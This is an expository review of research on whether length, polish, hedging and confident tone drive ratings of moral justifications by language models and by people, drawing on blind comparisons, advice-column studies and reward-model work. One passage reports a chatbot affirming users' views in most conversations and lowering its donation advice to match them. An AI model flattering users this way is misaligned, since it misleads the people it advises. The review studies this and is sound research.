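# How length, fluency, hedging and confident tone affect ratings of moral reasoning

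## What is rated, and what counts as a style effect

A moral justification is a text that gives reasons for a verdict, such as "wrong" or "permissible", on a moral question. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write these justifications. To judge their quality, researchers usually ask people to rate them, often alongside justifications written by humans. The models' texts often get higher ratings. According to The Psychologist, when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 people ten pairs of moral evaluations, the readers tended to rate the AI's texts as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes this result to the style of the texts.

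That explanation is hard to test because a model's text may contain better reasons than a person's, but it may also be longer, more fluent, more hedged or more confident. Length, fluency, hedging and confidence are surface features, which means they can change while the text's reasons, the weights it gives them and its verdict stay the same. To work out how much of a rating comes from the reasons and how much from surface features, researchers first have to define what raters are grading and what it would mean for style to raise the grade.

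### Grading without an answer key

To grade a model's verdicts, a researcher collects reference answers from a crowd or an expert and counts how often the model agrees. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 of them compare the model's judgments with some reference standard. They think this standard is mostly an illusion. Outside extreme cases, they argue, reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity, and nobody has a principled way to choose a rule for turning a crowd's split opinion into one "true" answer.

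Justifications don't have even a disputed answer key, because a good one can support either verdict. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas with marking criteria by experts in moral philosophy, includes a small test of this. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality justifications of around 500 words for one conclusion, and a second group wrote equally serious ones for the opposite conclusion. The mean scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which were not significantly different statistically. With only 30 dilemmas, the test could have missed a modest bias toward one side, but the result fits the benchmark's design, which scores the reasoning without requiring a particular verdict.

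There is also no fixed list of the right reasons. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had language models write marking criteria for the same dilemmas as experts, and each group included considerations the other lacked. They also divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Counting reasons would not reveal when a text does the first two well but the third poorly.

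So the rater has to form an impression. Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 27 evaluate the quality of the reasoning, and nearly all of those rely on people to assess qualities such as coherence, completeness and moral sophistication. Style can imitate each of these. Smooth transitions look like coherence, length looks like completeness, and academic vocabulary looks like sophistication. This doesn't prove that raters mistake these features of style for good reasoning, but the task includes very little to prevent it.

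### Raters, scores and choices

This research uses three kinds of rater. Lay people are the easiest to recruit and the most similar to the public that would read a model's advice. Experts are scarcer, and how well they agree depends on the question. When two experts independently checked *MoReBench* responses against single yes-or-no criteria, they agreed well (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.75), but this is weak evidence that they would agree on the overall merit of an essay.

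The third kind is the language-model judge, which is given a text and instructions for evaluating it. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reproduce typical prompts, including one for rating a text from 1 to 5 on several named dimensions and one for choosing the better of two texts. Such judges are now used to grade moral explanations too. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues used them to classify more than 600 responses to six classical dilemmas, to find out whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do.

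Those two prompts represent the two main formats. An absolute score rates one text alone on a fixed scale. A pairwise choice asks which of two texts is better, and a source's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The format strongly affects the results. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which the judge preferred one, rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise choice and 9% under absolute scoring. In a second experiment, the answers were equally good by design, since a program had checked that they all followed the same formatting instructions. Absolute scoring gave equal marks to 85–93% of the pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie in 2–7%.

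The judges were four open models from 2024, so the exact percentages are out of date. The first experiment used open-ended answers with no automatic check on quality, so some rewrites may simply have been better. When a judge gives two texts the same mark, style may have had no effect, or the judge may be too coarse to tell the texts apart. But when a judge must choose between two equally good texts, style is the only remaining basis for the choice.

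Pairwise choices also feed the reward model, a model that learns from human preferences to give any text a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Suppose text A has the score r(A) and text B the score r(B). The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

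Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the texts people chose score higher than the texts they rejected. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model as an absolute measuring device. The model is a proxy for the choices in its training data. If the people who made those choices favored confident prose, the model will give it higher scores too, and nothing in the training data marks that as a mistake.

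### Two routes from author to rating

A style effect is the change in a rating caused by changing a surface feature alone. Write R(c, s) for the rating of a text with content c (its reasons, their weights and its verdict) and style s. The style effect of moving from style s₀ to style s₁ is

R(c, s₁) − R(c, s₀)

averaged over many texts and raters. The content c is the same in both terms, and everything depends on that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the sensitivity of a reward model in the same way, as the expected change in reward when one attribute of a response changes and all else stays fixed.

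An ordinary comparison does not isolate the effect of style on ratings, because authors choose content and style together. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case for texts such as consumer complaints. A writer puts several correlated properties into a text, the reader perceives them, and all of them affect what the reader does next. In a moral justification, the author's reasons and style both affect the rating. A blind comparison, in which raters are not told who or what wrote each text, prevents prejudice for or against a known author, but it does not remove the effect of either reasons or style.

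Take a human text with content H and style h, and a model text with content M and style m. The raw difference in their ratings splits in two:

R(M, m) − R(H, h) = [R(M, h) − R(H, h)] + [R(M, m) − R(M, h)]

The first bracket is the effect of reasons and the second is the effect of style. Both contain R(M, h), the rating the model's reasons would get in the human's style, which is unknown because nobody wrote that text. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the human text scores 4.0 out of 7 and the model text 5.2. The same two scores are compatible with different splits of the gap between them. If the missing text would have scored 4.3, reasons account for 0.3 of the gap and style for 0.9. If it would have scored 5.0, reasons account for 1.0 and style for 0.2.

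The share due to style is not always a single number. Calculating it from the other missing text, the human's reasons in the model's style, gives a different result whenever style and content interact. This happens, for instance, if polish raises the ratings of a strong argument more than those of a weak one.

An experiment by Reber and colleagues shows how misleading a raw difference in average scores can be. They added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, left the other reviews alone, and scored all of them with a reward model. The averages made it look as if an opening vowel lowered a review's score, when the spelling mistakes were responsible. This apparent effect grew with the number of mistakes. Attributing a ratings gap between model and human texts to either "better moral reasoning" or "better style" risks the same error.

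A style effect is an isolated effect in the sense used by Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024). *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* distinguishes the isolated effect of a feature, with the distribution of the rest of the language held fixed, from its natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. For example, writers who hedge may also tend to consider more objections. The natural effect of hedging would then include the credit for those objections, which the isolated effect would exclude.

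### Why longer texts may deserve higher ratings

People most often fail to separate style from content when they study length. If longer justifications get higher ratings, raters may be biased toward length, or they may be rewarding longer texts for containing more reasons or answering an objection that shorter ones ignore. A correlation between length and rating does not show which explanation is correct.

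When Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of length on several leading reward models by rewriting the same responses, they found much smaller effects than a simple comparison of long and short responses gave. They suggest that "length bias" in these models may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language-model judges on two kinds of pair, to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In one kind, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. In the other, the longer answer was more complete. Three of the five judges favored the elaborated text (by +0.24 to +0.44, where zero is no preference), while a Claude model slightly disfavored it (−0.12). These four all picked the more complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore favor both padding and completeness, and a plain correlation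 between length and ratings would not separate the two.

Extra words sometimes add reasons, so a fair rater shouldn't ignore length altogether. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives a better standard for reward models, which is that length should make no difference when answers are equally correct. Its test uses grade-school math questions, where an answer can grow to hundreds of words and still be right. A moral justification has no correct answer to hold fixed. The nearest substitute is to hold the reasons, their weights and the verdict fixed, though this is harder to do with an actual paragraph than to define.

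### One broken promise, five versions

Here is a short justification to try it on. Mara promised to help her friend Tom move, and on the morning of the move she drove her neighbor to the hospital instead. The plain version runs:

> It was permissible for Mara to break her promise to help Tom move. He was counting on her, but her neighbor needed a ride to the hospital and nobody else could drive him. Getting the neighbor to a doctor mattered more than sparing Tom a delay.

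The verdict is "permissible". On one side stand the promise and Tom's reliance on it, on the other the neighbor's need and the lack of another driver, and the last sentence says which side weighs more. The padded version has the same content at about twice the length:

> It was permissible for Mara to break her promise to help Tom move. He was counting on her, but her neighbor needed a ride to the hospital and nobody else could drive him. Getting him to a doctor mattered more than sparing Tom a delay.

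The polished version stays close to the original length and changes the vocabulary and the joints between clauses:

> It was permissible for Mara to break her promise to help Tom move. She had given her word and Tom was relying on it, but her neighbor needed a ride to the hospital and no one else could take him. Getting him medical care mattered more than sparing Tom a delay.

The hedged version adds six words to the plain one:

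> It was probably permissible for Mara to break her promise to help Tom move. He was counting on her, but her neighbor needed a ride to the hospital and nobody else could drive him. It seems to me that getting the neighbor to a doctor mattered more than sparing Tom a delay.

The authoritative version adds five:

> It was unquestionably permissible for Mara to break her promise to help Tom move. She had given her word and he was counting on her, but her neighbor needed a ride to the hospital and nobody else could drive him. The fact is that getting him to a doctor mattered more than sparing Tom a delay.

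If raters score a polished and an unpolished version of the same reasoning differently, the difference is a style effect. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because readers may follow the polished version more easily and so give its reasons the credit they deserve.

A small change in wording could also make any of these versions say something new. A writer padding the second sentence will naturally explain that promises let other people make plans, which adds a reason but no fact about Mara or Tom. A rule of "no new facts" is therefore too loose for moral answers, though it is good enough for factual ones. In the polished version, "required urgent care" would make the neighbor sicker, and "a trivial delay" would give Tom's side less weight. In the authoritative version, "mattered far more" would change the weighing, and "any ethicist would agree" would add expert opinion as another reason.

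Hedges are the hardest style feature to vary without changing the content. "Probably permissible" leaves the verdict as it was, but "her neighbor may have needed a ride" weakens a fact on which the argument rests. Even the first hedge is arguably more than a change of style. If the case really is close, "probably" is more accurate than "unquestionably", and a rater who prefers it could be rewarding good judgment about uncertainty, which many people would count as part of moral reasoning. A caveat, which adds a limit, an exception or an opposing consideration, usually changes the content more than a hedge does. Adding "unless Tom would have lost his apartment" to any of the five versions introduces a condition under which the verdict might change, so a rater who scores that version higher may be responding to a reason rather than to style.

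## Blind comparisons of model and human moral justifications

The claim that language models justify moral judgments better than people rests on a few experiments published since 2023. Most are blind comparisons of texts by a model and a human on the same moral question. The human writers range from undergraduates and paid survey participants to a philosopher with a newspaper column. Some researchers did much more than others to make the two texts look alike, which affects what a win for the model means.

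### GPT-4 against undergraduates

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues used ten short descriptions of bad behavior. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint for drug money, and five broke a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. Two trained raters picked the best answer to each question, looking for at least 150 characters and at least one moral reason, and considering how much they agreed with the answer. The researchers gave GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, the same questions but kept its first answer every time, so the selection favored the humans.

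A sample of 286 US adults, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, read the ten pairs side by side. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which author was more intelligent and which response they agreed with more, by choosing one text or "no preference". Participants were not told that a machine had written some of the texts, and only seven guessed this when the researchers asked them afterwards who might have written them.

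For each of the ten pairs, choosing GPT-4's text counted as −1, choosing the student's as +1 and "no preference" as 0, so a participant's total on one question could range from −10 to +10. The average for agreement was −2.10, which means that participants on average chose GPT-4's text about two more times than the students'. A participant could score −2, for example, by choosing GPT-4 five times and the students three times, with no preference in the other two pairs. The table below converts the main averages into rough win rates by splitting the "no preference" answers evenly between the two sides.

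| Question | GPT-4's net lead, in pairs out of ten | Rough win rate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | 65% |
| More rational | 2.40 | 62% |
| Agree with more | 2.10 | 61% |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | 58% |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | 56% |
| Fairer | 1.12 | 56% |
| Better person | 1.08 | 55% |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | 50% |

These leads are modest, even though Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect size for overall quality (r = 0.64). This r is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants, and it mostly reflects how consistently people leaned toward GPT-4. It would also have been large if every participant had preferred GPT-4 by a single pair out of ten.

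GPT-4's lead was biggest on intelligence and rationality, and it had no lead on compassion. Formal, well-organized prose could produce this pattern, since it makes an author look clever without making them look kind. Better arguments could also produce it. The preference for GPT-4 was also stronger for moral transgressions than for breaches of convention. This difference is a little harder to explain by style alone, because the same model wrote both sets of answers, but its style may have suited the grave cases better than the trivial ones.

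Without a length limit, GPT-4 wrote much longer answers than the students did. Because this could bias the ratings, the researchers told the model to answer as directly as possible and in no more than 600 characters. Its answers then averaged 405 characters (from 331 to 467), 25% more than the students' average of 324 (from 192 to 560). The researchers did not shorten them further because they wanted to keep the model's natural way of writing, but they varied the line spacing to make the difference less visible.

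They also corrected the grammar of both sets and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which began almost all of GPT-4's answers. This made the texts more alike, but removing the hedge also made GPT-4's answers sound more confident than the originals. The experiment can't show whether this helped or hurt the model.

The edits did not change the vocabulary. In the robbery pair, the student writes that the robber hurt an innocent man and took a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. In GPT-4's version, the threat violates the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy, and spending the money on drugs perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's version sounds more academic, but it also includes an appeal to a right, which the student's doesn't. Someone who preferred it could have been responding to the extra reason, the vocabulary or both.

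Once participants knew that a chatbot had written one text in each pair, 80% of them identified it correctly more than half the time. When asked how the texts differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length, while only 40% mentioned the variety of reasons. These answers fit the view of the published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, but they are weak evidence for it, because participants gave them after the ratings and the features that identify a chatbot's text may not be the ones that make its reasoning look good. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because readers use word choice to work out what a text means. They recommend repeating the experiment with more closely matched lengths.

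### GPT models against professional columnists

Advice columns are a harder test for a model than a few sentences from a first philosophy course, because columnists write for a living and answer readers' real problems. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) picked 50 questions at random from ten well-known columns and showed each of 404 people one question with two answers, the columnist's and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

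The win on completeness may partly reflect length. According to the AI news site The Decoder, a second survey of 401 people found a slightly smaller advantage for ChatGPT, which was "not solely due to more detailed responses", so detail could still explain a good part of it. ChatGPT also won on empathy, whereas GPT-4 had no lead over the students on compassion. The tasks probably account for some of this difference, because replying to somebody in trouble gives a columnist an opportunity to be kind that explaining why armed robbery is wrong does not.

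*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people rate moral explanations and advice. In the first, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people. They rated the model's as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4o's advice scored significantly higher than Appiah's for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, but the difference in nuance was not significant.

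Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-4o used more moral words and more positive words than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage, though not all of it. Positive wording is mostly a matter of style, but moral wording is harder to classify because it can be part of the argument. Calling a secret "a breach of trust" rather than "awkward", for example, gives a reason against keeping it. Adjusting the ratings for moral vocabulary would therefore remove some of the effect of the reasoning along with that of the style.

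This comparison has two further problems. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data covers at least part of the period when the test columns were published, so the model may have read some of Appiah's answers. The other problem is the raters. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who read a dilemma quickly may struggle to accept an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. He thinks it is wrongheaded to treat the average judgment of casual crowd workers as more reliable than Appiah's.

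### Matching Appiah's length and format

An earlier experiment with the same column avoids the first problem and reduces the second. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) used 20 Ethicist dilemmas that the New York Times published between May and August 2023. Its version of GPT-4 had not changed since March of that year, so Appiah's answers couldn't have been in the training data.

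The researchers also tried to match Appiah's style. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate and told it to write three or four long paragraphs in the first person. They revised these instructions until the length and paragraphing matched his, without assessing the quality of the advice. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343, so the model had no advantage in length.

The raters were 100 people recruited online, 90 MBA students at the Wharton business school, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some raters saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. The others saw both pieces and had to choose the more useful one.

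| Raters | Mean score for Appiah | Mean score for GPT-4 | Choices won by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% of 517 |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% of 263 |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% of 110 |

The scores are practically identical. Meincke and colleagues, who published this experiment as the pilot for their 2026 article, estimated the overall difference at d = 0.08 in GPT-4's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.30. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.08 means that a randomly chosen score for GPT-4 would be higher than a randomly chosen score for Appiah about 52% of the time.

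The three groups together chose GPT-4's text 57% of the time, significantly more than half, although the online participants were the only group with a significant preference on its own. This doesn't contradict the tie in the scores, because people who have to choose between two equally useful texts may choose by style, as language-model judges seem to.

This small preference shrank in a larger experiment, for which Meincke and colleagues recruited 642 new participants online and used the same 20 dilemmas. One group saw both pieces of advice without labels and chose GPT-4's in 53.7% of cases. A second group saw the same texts with truthful labels and chose GPT-4's in 46.8%. A third group saw no advice and was asked whether they would rather hear from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in only 27.4% of cases. Labeling the texts lowered GPT-4's share by about seven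 points, more than its entire lead over an even split in the blind group, which is a good reason to make such comparisons blind.

A version of GPT-4 imitating Appiah roughly tied with him in Terwiesch and Meincke's experiment, while GPT-4o beat him on almost every measure in the experiment by Dillion and colleagues. The two experiments also used different models, dilemmas and questions, so the results don't establish that the imitation made the difference and that GPT-4o won through style. The questions matter because people may find two answers equally useful and still consider one more moral. Terwiesch and Meincke could have tested the style explanation by also having GPT-4 answer the same dilemmas in its own style, but they didn't.

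GPT-4 copied the layout and first person of Appiah's column better than its vocabulary. One reader had hidden a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month from his spouse and wondered whether to confess. GPT-4's reply contained a warning about a "chasm of mistrust" and a question about what else might be "lurking in the shadows". In the reply that GPT-4 was given as an example, Appiah wrote much more drily and cited what a scholar of Judaism had told him about inheritance. Even so, almost all the experts said they found it hard to guess which answers came from the AI.

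Readers noticed some differences in the advice itself. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who read the labeled advice chose the AI less often than people who had read nothing. These included dilemmas about holding a spot on the beach with unattended belongings and about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Meincke and colleagues observed that Appiah gave clear directions in these cases, while GPT-4's advice was abstract. This was an exploratory reading of a few examples, but it suggests that whether people reward smooth prose depends partly on what it recommends.

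Terwiesch himself doesn't think the experiments isolate the quality of the reasoning. He told Scientific American that a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive writer can convince readers that the advice is good. According to the 2026 article, its participants also judged the substance and the writing together.

### Cases with irrelevant details

A letter to an advice column already sets out the dilemma for the model, and an editor has probably cut the irrelevant details. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that such material makes models look better than they are, because they don't have to notice for themselves what is morally important.

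They gave six language models and a group of ordinary people the same five tasks for each case:

1. Identify the morally relevant features.
2. Give each feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 100.
3. Explain why each feature matters.
4. Reach an overall judgment.
5. Say what further information would help.

Twenty-two people recruited online wrote the human answers, four to six per case, and the researchers chose the one with the most extensive and persuasive justifications. Other people recruited online then compared the answers in pairs, with one question for each task. The questions referred to both authors as "participants". The article gives no text lengths.

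The first experiment used 12 cases from published datasets and 590 graders. Kilov and colleagues analyzed the graders' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, setting the human answers' score at zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which corresponds to graders preferring its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. It scored 0.18, or about 54%, for explaining why the features matter, which is the task closest to writing a justification. No other model had a significant lead on that task. None of the six models did significantly worse than the humans on any task.

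The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases and 586 graders. The researchers had removed morally loaded language from the cases, which mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The models' advantage in identifying relevant features disappeared, and for some models it reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, which means it would beat the human answer only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than the humans, and GPT-4o no longer differed from them. The models and humans did not differ significantly in explaining why features matter or in reaching a conclusion. Gemini was better than the humans at asking for further information.

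This is some of the best evidence that lay graders pay attention to content. The models presumably wrote just as fluently in the second experiment as in the first, so they should have kept their lead if fluency alone had earned it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the second experiment also used different human writers, and most of its graders lived in the United Kingdom instead of North America. Graders might also have rewarded the models' style equally in both experiments, with weaker content outweighing that advantage in the second. Kilov and colleagues list differences in style as a limitation and suggest having models rephrase the human answers. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may cope better with irrelevant details.

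The second experiment also included answers by professional moral philosophers, again with the best one chosen for each case. The graders rated them no better than the answers from the general public. Philosophers may have no special advantage on everyday cases, or lay graders may not recognize that advantage, which was Marcus's concern about Appiah. An overall preference can't distinguish these possibilities, but a checklist of reasons like the one in *MoReBench* might help.

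The graders' agreement with one another is also inconclusive. In the first experiment, an average of 72% of graders sided with the majority on each comparison. Each comparison had only about 12 graders, so random choices would produce an average majority of a little over 60%. The graders agreed more than chance would predict, but they were far from unanimous.

Very short texts leave less room for style, but the same ambiguity appears in them. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked readers in 14 languages to choose the better moral for a story and collected more than 2,100 choices. Readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. All the morals had gone through the same machine translation, which partly controlled for style because it probably smoothed out some clumsy human phrasing. Wu and Piper still consider fluency and polish a possible cause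 of the preference.

The morals also differed in content. When GPT-4o labeled them using a standard list of ten human values, 36% of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 3% of the models' morals. Readers may have liked the models' morals because they stated familiar values more clearly. The set of human morals may also have been slightly weaker than it should have been. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12% of them for looking too much like a model's, and some of those may have been good morals written by people.

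### Advice in a live conversation

Most of these comparisons show raters a verdict together with the reasons for it. In *A moral Turing test*, for example, each justification came with a yes or a no. Raters may therefore score a justification higher because they agree with its verdict.

An experiment on live advice partly rules out this explanation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how they would divide the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5 in a text chat, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

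Participants rated the model far above the human advisors on rationality (d = 0.98), trustworthiness (0.92), and the persuasiveness (0.91) and quality (0.89) of its advice. With a d of 0.9, a randomly chosen rating of the model would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human advisor about 74% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4 and Appiah.

When they suggested a specific donation, the model and the human advisors recommended similar amounts, averaging £36.7 and £35.9 respectively. Different recommendations are therefore unlikely to explain the gap in ratings, although this evidence covers only the 64% of model conversations and 33% of human conversations in which the advisor suggested an amount.

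The experiment measured how much people donated as well as how they rated the advice. Final donations averaged £25.8 after talking to the model, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and none of these differences was significant. The 95% confidence intervals extend about £4 on either side of each average, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, people who described the model's advice as much more convincing did not donate very different amounts from those who got advice from a person or no advice.

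The experiment can't separate the effect of the model's reasons on the ratings from the effect of its style, because its advice was both longer and more substantive. The model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, about eight times the human advisors' 64.5. The odds that it explained a recommendation were about ten times those for a human advisor, and it more often shared facts about the charity. The human advisors were also a much weaker comparison than Appiah, since they were other survey participants writing a few lines in a chat.

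The model was also more agreeable. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors, and participants noticed that its advice matched their initial opinions. When Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested little more than a third of that on average. The researchers conclude that it had accommodated the user's perspective. Agreement is part of a text's content, but it doesn't make the reasons any better, and it may raise the rating.

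This comparison wasn't blind, because the researchers told participants truthfully whether they would be chatting with a model or a person. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, labels made people less likely to choose the model's advice, so blind ratings of ChatGPT-5.5 might have been even higher. But people may also expect a chatbot to be rational, which could have raised its rationality scores, where it had its largest lead.

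Everyone in the model condition believed they were talking to a model, but only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they were talking to a person. Maier and colleagues repeated the main analyses without the participants who didn't believe this, and the results barely changed, so doubts about whether the advisors were human don't explain the human advisors' low ratings. The check doesn't show how participants would have rated the model's advice if they had thought a person was writing it.

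## Length

In several of these comparisons, such as the one between ChatGPT-5.5 and the human advisors, the model wrote more than the people did. Extra length could raise a rating because a longer text has room for more reasons, seems to have taken more effort, or gives the rater more chances to find something to agree with. Whether the higher rating is a style effect depends on which of these explanations is true.

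### Padding and added reasons

A 50-word defense of Mara's broken promise to help Tom can mention her neighbor's trip to the hospital and little else. A 200-word defense can also discuss whether Tom could have found another helper and what Mara now owes him. A rater who prefers the longer text because it covers these points is grading its content rather than its length.

Length may also affect ratings by suggesting effort. A rater who sees four paragraphs may assume that the author thought hard, and may give credit for that before weighing any of the reasons. The rater would give this credit as readily for padding as for new arguments, so this is strictly a style effect.

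The chance of finding something agreeable is harder to classify. People disagree about which moral considerations matter, so a text that includes more of them is more likely to include one a particular rater accepts. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each reason has a 40% chance of convincing a rater, independently of the others. A text with one reason would convince 40% of raters, while a text with three would convince 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, of at least one of them. The longer text would be rated higher because of its content, even though none of its reasons is better than the one in the short text. By the same arithmetic, the longer text would be rated lower if raters paid more attention to the reasons they reject.

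Padding a text is the cleanest way to test for a style effect, because it adds words without adding reasons. Adding a reason changes both length and content, so to measure the reason's effect, researchers would have to compare the result with a text padded to the same length. Many available studies used no padding and only compared long texts with short ones.

### Essay scores

Researchers who study student essays disagree about whether examiners are right to reward length. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier studies, most of which found a correlation of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and score. For the essay in the SAT, the American college admission test, word count explained 39% of the variance in scores, a correlation of about 0.62. The researchers who calculated the SAT figure defended the examiners, arguing that it takes a certain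 length to develop an argument.

In a study of primary school writing that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, length correlated at 0.62 with ratings of meaning and purpose but only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling. Length may have swayed raters more when they had no errors to count, or the longer texts may actually have expressed more.

Fleckenstein and colleagues then analyzed 2,389 English essays by secondary school students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to discuss whether a teacher's ability to relate well with students matters more than excellent knowledge of the subject. They had to give arguments and counterarguments and state their own opinion, so the task was fairly similar to writing a moral justification. Trained raters scored the essays from 0 to 5.

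The students' English proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38% of the variance in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. With the other variables held constant, an essay 82 words longer (one standard deviation) scored about 0.3 points higher.

Proficiency doesn't explain this large effect of length, but the quality of the essays could. The proficiency estimates came from grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' opinions of their own writing, none of which measures how good the arguments in a particular essay were. If two students know English equally well and one thinks of an extra argument, that student will probably write more and deserve a higher score.

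To get closer to a causal answer, Fleckenstein and colleagues ran an experiment with 84 trainee teachers. They chose 45 of the essays so that length was unrelated to the trained raters' scores. Each trainee rated nine, one for every combination of short, medium or long with an official score of 2, 3 or 4. The trainees gave these average ratings:

| Official score | Short (up to 261 words) | Medium (262–318) | Long (319 or more) |
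|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees rated short essays an average of 0.41 points higher than long ones. Fleckenstein and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.94, but this is based on comparisons within each trainee's ratings, which exclude differences between trainees. The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations relative to the spread of all the ratings. Most of the gap comes from the weakest essays.

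The experiment holds the official score fixed, but essays with the same score may differ in quality. If the trained raters gave credit for length, a long essay could score 2 with worse arguments than a short essay would need. A trainee who ignored length would then rate the long essay lower, as these trainees did. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge this problem but find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained raters. They think the trainees undervalued length.

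Their own account gives some reason for doubt. The raters had learned in training to value length in this type of essay, and two earlier studies had found slightly stronger correlations between length and score among experienced raters than among novices. Training could have produced the bias as easily as removed it. Neither analysis can settle the matter, because the researchers never presented the same essay at two lengths.

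### Human preferences and reward models

People who compare chatbots' answers also tend to choose the longer ones. MT-Bench contains 80 two-part questions, chatbots' answers to them, and human experts' votes on which answers are better. According to *InspectorRAGet* (2024), an answer's length correlates strongly with its win rate in these data, whether the judge is a human expert or GPT-4.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, varied the detail in GPT-4's answers to everyday questions. They asked it to be concise, to be detailed, or, in a longer instruction, to be detailed, relevant and logical. People and a GPT-4 judge then compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. A further comparison used opposing answers that GPT-4 had written to a similar length. The table shows how often each kind of answer won.

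| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary opponent | GPT-4 judge, ordinary opponent | People, opponent of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% |

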